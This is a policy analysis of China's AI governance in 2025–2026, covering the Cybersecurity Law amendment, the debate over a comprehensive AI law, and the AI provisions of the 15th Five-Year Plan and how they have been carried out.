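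The amendment widens the law's reach abroad, but its effects are uncertain. Under the old law, Chinese authorities could pursue foreign organisations and individuals for attacks and similar acts against critical infrastructure. They can now pursue anyone abroad whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity, and can freeze assets if the consequences are severe. A foreign group that used an AI agent to break into an ordinary Chinese company would now be covered. It is less clear whether the law would cover a foreign developer that merely offered a chatbot the Chinese government disliked, because the law defines cybersecurity in terms of attacks, misuse and accidents affecting networks, not opinions.

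### Use in AI cases since January 2026

Enforcement against AI companies must rely on the law's other provisions. In the clearest case since the amendment took effect, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law among other rules when it acted against three ByteDance apps over labeling in April 2026. The orders and warnings that followed were already possible under the old law, so the case offers little evidence about the effect of the new fines.

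An earlier example shows that an "AI case" under this law may have little to do with AI. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, described an app that secretly collected information about which other apps its users installed and deleted. It also demanded unnecessary access to their storage when they uploaded AI-made profile pictures. Regulators fined the developer under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law for ordinary over-collection of data, apparently before the amendment took effect.

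Public information is too poor to show whether regulators have used the higher tiers of Article 61 or 69 against an AI company. DigiChina noted in 2022 that the CAC leaves most punishments to its local counterparts and that the full decisions in its cases had not been published. Readers cannot tell from a press notice that cites "the Cybersecurity Law" which duty a company broke or how the regulator chose the penalty. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, which fits the view that Article 20 has had little direct effect.

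### Whether China needs a single AI law

Caixin presented the amendment as part of a shift away from a comprehensive AI law, on which work had stalled. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan omitted the draft and mentioned only advancing legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

Supporters of a single AI law already have drafts to work from. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) summarises a later draft by another group of scholars, which includes compliance duties, supervision, special attention to "critical AI" and penalties. Article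 20 leaves these out. At present, agency rules set AI companies' duties, and laws written for networks and personal data set the penalties. A single statute could combine these duties and penalties, give them higher authority, and settle how developers, service providers and users share liability when an AI system causes harm.

The main argument for regulating AI piece by piece is that it poses different problems in different industries. In their July 2026 interview in China Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin argued that comprehensive laws are too general and that rules for particular sectors are more precise. Courts, local legislatures and pilot programmes can meanwhile show what works. Zhang Yanlai also thinks adding clauses to existing laws is more practical while a comprehensive law is not ready. Zhi and Dai still want a single law once conditions allow, and they list the allocation of liability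 among the priorities for the next three to five years.

The draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading on 25 August 2026, shows the advantages of the piecemeal approach better than Article 20, which is very general. According to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026), the draft's new chapter on autonomous vehicles covers when they may use public roads, how to handle traffic violations and what insurance they need. Lawmakers could write those provisions without first deciding what counts as AI or which agency should supervise all of it.

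Agencies and courts have continued to issue other rules, drafts and guidance. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments consulted on measures for the ethics review of AI research and development. In September 2025 a national standards committee and its partners released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks and countermeasures. Binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Inside Privacy explains that operators have four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of at least a million people's personal data. In December 2025 the CAC sought comments on draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zou says they clarify how judges should treat face-swapping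 and voice cloning.

Official support for a single AI law partly recovered in 2026. In May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, a firmer commitment than its 2025 wording, and the new five-year plan also calls for better AI laws. The Standing Committee had been more cautious in March, and no official draft of a comprehensive law appears to have reached it by December 2026. The original Cybersecurity Law took about 17 months from first reading to adoption. At a similar pace, an AI bill submitted in early 2027 would pass in mid-2028.

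## AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan instructs officials on AI for 2026 to 2030. It calls for better AI laws. Unlike Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, it also calls for all three of the systems Xi wanted in April 2025: monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The plan consists of two documents, and only the second mentions these systems.

The Party's Central Committee adopted the first document, the Recommendations, on 23 October 2025. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) describes it as a long list of Party priorities, many of them unrelated. The State Council then used the Recommendations to draft the much more detailed Outline, which the NPC approved on 12 March 2026.

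### What the plan obliges officials to do

The Outline's last chapters explain how the government will carry out the plan. Every region and department must make detailed arrangements for its share of the work and report on progress to the Central Committee, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. The NPC Standing Committee receives a mid-term evaluation and the full NPC a final one. Changing the plan midway requires approval from both the Central Committee and the Standing Committee.

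Officials are under the most pressure to meet the plan's binding indicators, because the Outline requires authorities to assign responsibility for each of them. Eight of the 20 main indicators are binding, and they cover schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air and water quality, forests, grain and energy production. None of the 20 measures AI, so an official could neglect AI safety without missing any of these targets. The closest indicator is a non-binding target to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The Outline also calls for authorities to assign responsibility for tasks related to "security safeguards", which could include AI risks, but its AI chapters do not name an agency to manage those risks.

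The plan places no duties on companies, but Charles Sun of Yale argues in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), that it influences them through subsidies and government purchasing. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Sun adds that the developer Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because large public contracts required it in practice. The Outline's AI chapters contain no similar purchasing incentive for safety.

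### AI in the Recommendations

Most of the AI content is in item 14, on digital development. It calls for breakthroughs in basic theories and core technologies, and for a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It also calls for officials to extend the AI Plus initiative to every sector.

One sentence covers AI governance. In Xinhua's English version, China must "strengthen governance over AI" and refine the relevant "laws, regulations, policies, systems, application standards, and ethical codes". These are the April readout's four kinds of rule, in the same order. The match suggests a link to the April session, although the same leaders may just have reused an agreed formula.

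Xi wanted officials to speed up this work, whereas item 14 only calls for refining the rules. CSET's translation manager thinks Xinhua's version loses much of the Chinese text's nuance, so small differences in wording may not mean much. It is more significant that the sentence omits monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Recommendations use similar language for other problems, but not for AI. Item 51 calls for better monitoring and early warning of floods and other natural disasters, and item 37 does the same for employment.

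Item 50, on national security, also calls for stronger security capacity in ten "emerging domains", including AI, data, biology, nuclear energy and outer space. It doesn't specify whether the concern is AI that malfunctions, hostile uses of AI or dependence on foreign technology. The item's top priority is political security, so the concern probably includes control of information.

The remaining references are brief. Item 8 lists embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) among the industries of the future. Item 24 includes AI in cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. Item 53 calls for "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them, but does not use the term AI.

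### What the Outline adds

The Outline repeats the four kinds of rule and adds much more on how to manage AI risks.

| Subject | Readout, April 2025 | Recommendations, October 2025 | Outline, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules | Write and improve them faster | Refine them | Improve them |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI | Build these systems | Not mentioned | Strengthen a framework covering all three |
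| Algorithm registration and security assessment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Strengthen both |
| Specific harms from AI | None named | None named | Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches |
| General AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explore pathways towards it |
| International work | Help poorer countries; form an early global framework of rules and standards | Cooperate on AI with Belt and Road countries | Help found a world AI organisation; support poorer countries; build a broad governance framework |

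The main passage, in chapter 14, calls for a risk management system covering the "full lifecycle" of AI, which presumably runs from design and training to use and withdrawal. It also calls for a stronger framework of security monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

Such a system could cover harmful chatbot advice and other failures that the Cybersecurity Law's chapter on warning and response probably misses. But the Outline does not specify what officials should monitor, how serious a problem must be to trigger a warning, or who could order a company to withdraw a model.

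Chapter 13 of the Outline uses similar words with a different meaning. It calls for using AI to improve "monitoring and early warning" and "real-time response" in security work generally, rather than for monitoring risks from AI itself.

Much of the rest of chapter 14 builds on existing rules. Companies already have to register certain algorithms and carry out security assessments, and the Outline calls for strengthening both systems and transparency. It is more exploratory on who owns AI output and how developers, operators and users should share rights and liabilities.

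The three named harms are also familiar to Chinese regulators, who had rules on deepfakes and personal data before the plan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls them a "narrow slice" of the possible risks. The passage does not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making weapons, or systems that escape human control. Concordia AI defends the general wording as sensible in a document that must stay useful for five years. That is a fair defence, but ministries will have to decide which dangers the monitoring system covers.

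Two research provisions could help with that work. One calls for deeper research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and for more work on AI data governance and security. The other calls for a comprehensive system for evaluating what models can do. It appears in a passage about improving algorithms and may be meant for comparing performance, but the same kind of testing could reveal dangerous abilities.

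The Outline is more specific about jobs than the Recommendations, which referred only to the effects of "emerging technologies" on employment. The Outline names AI and calls for a survey mechanism to track its effects, along with support for keeping people in work, retraining them and helping them find new jobs. Another chapter proposes using AI to create jobs. According to Concordia AI, the government announced earlier in 2026 that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and jobs.

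### "Exploring" general AI

Chapter 12 encourages research on AI agents, embodied intelligence and several other technologies, as well as "exploring pathways towards general AI". According to Concordia AI, no major national policy document had used the Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023.

Translators disagree about how to translate the Chinese term. EUCLERA uses "general AI", while Concordia AI and Paul Triolo use "artificial general intelligence". Concordia AI cautions that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI". Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI" because she argues that the Chinese term refers to a wide range of uses, whereas American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence.

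The choice of term affects how ambitious the plan sounds. "AGI" suggests an attempt to match human abilities across most tasks, while "general-purpose AI" could describe a chatbot already on sale. The word "pathways" favors the more ambitious reading, since there would be little need to look for a path to something companies already offer. But the Outline sets no date or target for general AI, and the government's annual work report for 2026 omits it. Costigan takes this to mean officials see it as a longer-term goal. The sentence is best read as permitting the research rather than committing the country to building AGI.

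### Comparison with the 14th plan

According to Concordia AI, the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The new plan is more concerned with using AI throughout the economy. The 14th plan did briefly refer to faster innovation in AI safety technology, as Concordia AI's analysis notes despite its heading, "AI safety enters China's Five-Year Plan for the first time". The new plan discusses safety in more detail and pays more attention to regulation.

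The number of times the plan mentions AI gives a rough idea of the change. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also writing in the DigiChina collection, found 52 mentions, up from six in the 14th plan. Concordia AI found 30 in the new plan. Neither explains the method. The counts may differ because only one includes the Outline's boxes, which list projects separately from the main text. In EUCLERA's English version, the box on AI Plus alone contains 21 mentions of AI, almost the whole gap between the two counts. But the Chinese text may repeat the term less often, and Concordia AI may have counted passages instead of individual words. By either count, the increase since the 14th plan is large.

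### How analysts read the plan

Analysts disagree about how strongly the plan promotes AI. Triolo calls AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". In the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models in one index that March. Caixin's summary of the commentary attributes the caution partly to fear of labour-market disruption.

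Both descriptions fit parts of the text. The Outline calls for AI in factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices, which supports Triolo's description. It is much more restrained about the most advanced models. Its main indicators include no numerical target for AI, and it mentions general AI only briefly.

Triolo also sees a more "security-driven" technology agenda than in the 14th plan, which China drafted before the main American controls on chip exports. Security here means reliable access to chips, software and other technology that foreign governments could cut off. Concordia AI looks instead at harm from AI systems themselves. It finds the amount of safety content notable for a general economic plan but sees no sharp break with the policies of 2024 and 2025. It also says the plan's language on monitoring, warning and response closely mirrors Xi's remarks in April 2025.

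Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees regulation in the plan as a way to promote new industries. Zhang points to two methods in chapter 5:

- **Sandbox regulation:** the government lets companies test a technology within set limits while it works out rules. Zhang's example is driverless taxis, which now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities.
- **Trigger-based regulation:** the government lets a technology develop and intervenes when concrete risks emerge. Zhang acknowledges that the resulting swings in policy can frighten investors.

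Zhang's argument works well for driverless cars, which cannot use public roads until the law allows them to. It is less convincing for chatbots and image generators. Zhang thinks China has applied a similarly permissive approach to generative AI, but providers must already register algorithms, assess security and label content, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Chapter 14 would strengthen the registration and security assessment requirements.

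Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Murphy notes that it calls for sharing state-funded research with companies but does not explain who would get the data or how licensing fees would work. The criticism applies at least as well to the AI risk system, for which the Outline sets no deadline, budget or lead agency. Murphy's and Concordia AI's readings seem the most useful for judging the safety provisions. The Outline adds the April agenda to the government's work programme in unusual detail, but officials still have to design most of what it describes.

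### Follow-up by December 2026

The annual reports that leaders presented alongside the Outline in March 2026 gave some early signs of their priorities. Premier Li Qiang's Government Work Report called for "improving AI governance", the first time such language had appeared in that report, according to Concordia AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, went further and promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The NPC Standing Committee was more cautious, promising to strengthen legislative research on AI in nearly the same words as a year earlier, although its report now gave AI a separate sentence.

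A proposal from the same meetings suggests that China still lacked a dedicated system for AI emergencies. In People's Daily, Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the national political advisory body, called for several departments to set up a joint mechanism for managing such emergencies, with regular drills. By December 2026, no agency appears to have published a design for this mechanism or for the wider life-cycle system.

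The NPC Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, but the change has nothing to do with AI, although the law would be an obvious place for new duties on AI emergencies. According to the Xinhua text carried by the military news site 中国军网, the decision alters one phrase in Article 29, moving a task from departments at county level and above to those at provincial level and above. Many of the decision's changes to other laws concern which governments must draw up plans for matters such as forests, grasslands and wetlands. The package therefore seems to reflect the Outline's call for fewer and better plans, not its provisions on AI risk.

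Regulators have done more about the harms that the Outline names. The Outline commits the government to continuing the Qinglang campaigns, and the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse fits that commitment. But Mei Danowski of the research group Natto Thoughts writes in the DigiChina collection that the series began in 2016. The CAC was also already targeting AI misuse in 2025, so the 2026 campaign would probably have gone ahead without the new plan.

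The clearest progress has been on the Outline's call for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported the signing of its founding agreement in July. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China, its initiator and host, was the first to ratify.

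The organisation was still being set up at that point. Guo said its work would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South, the term Chinese officials use for developing countries. This closely matches Xi's promise in April 2025 to help poorer countries develop their AI abilities. There is less evidence of progress on Xi's call for global rules. The Outline encourages interested countries to write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical guidelines together, but Guo announced no such work.
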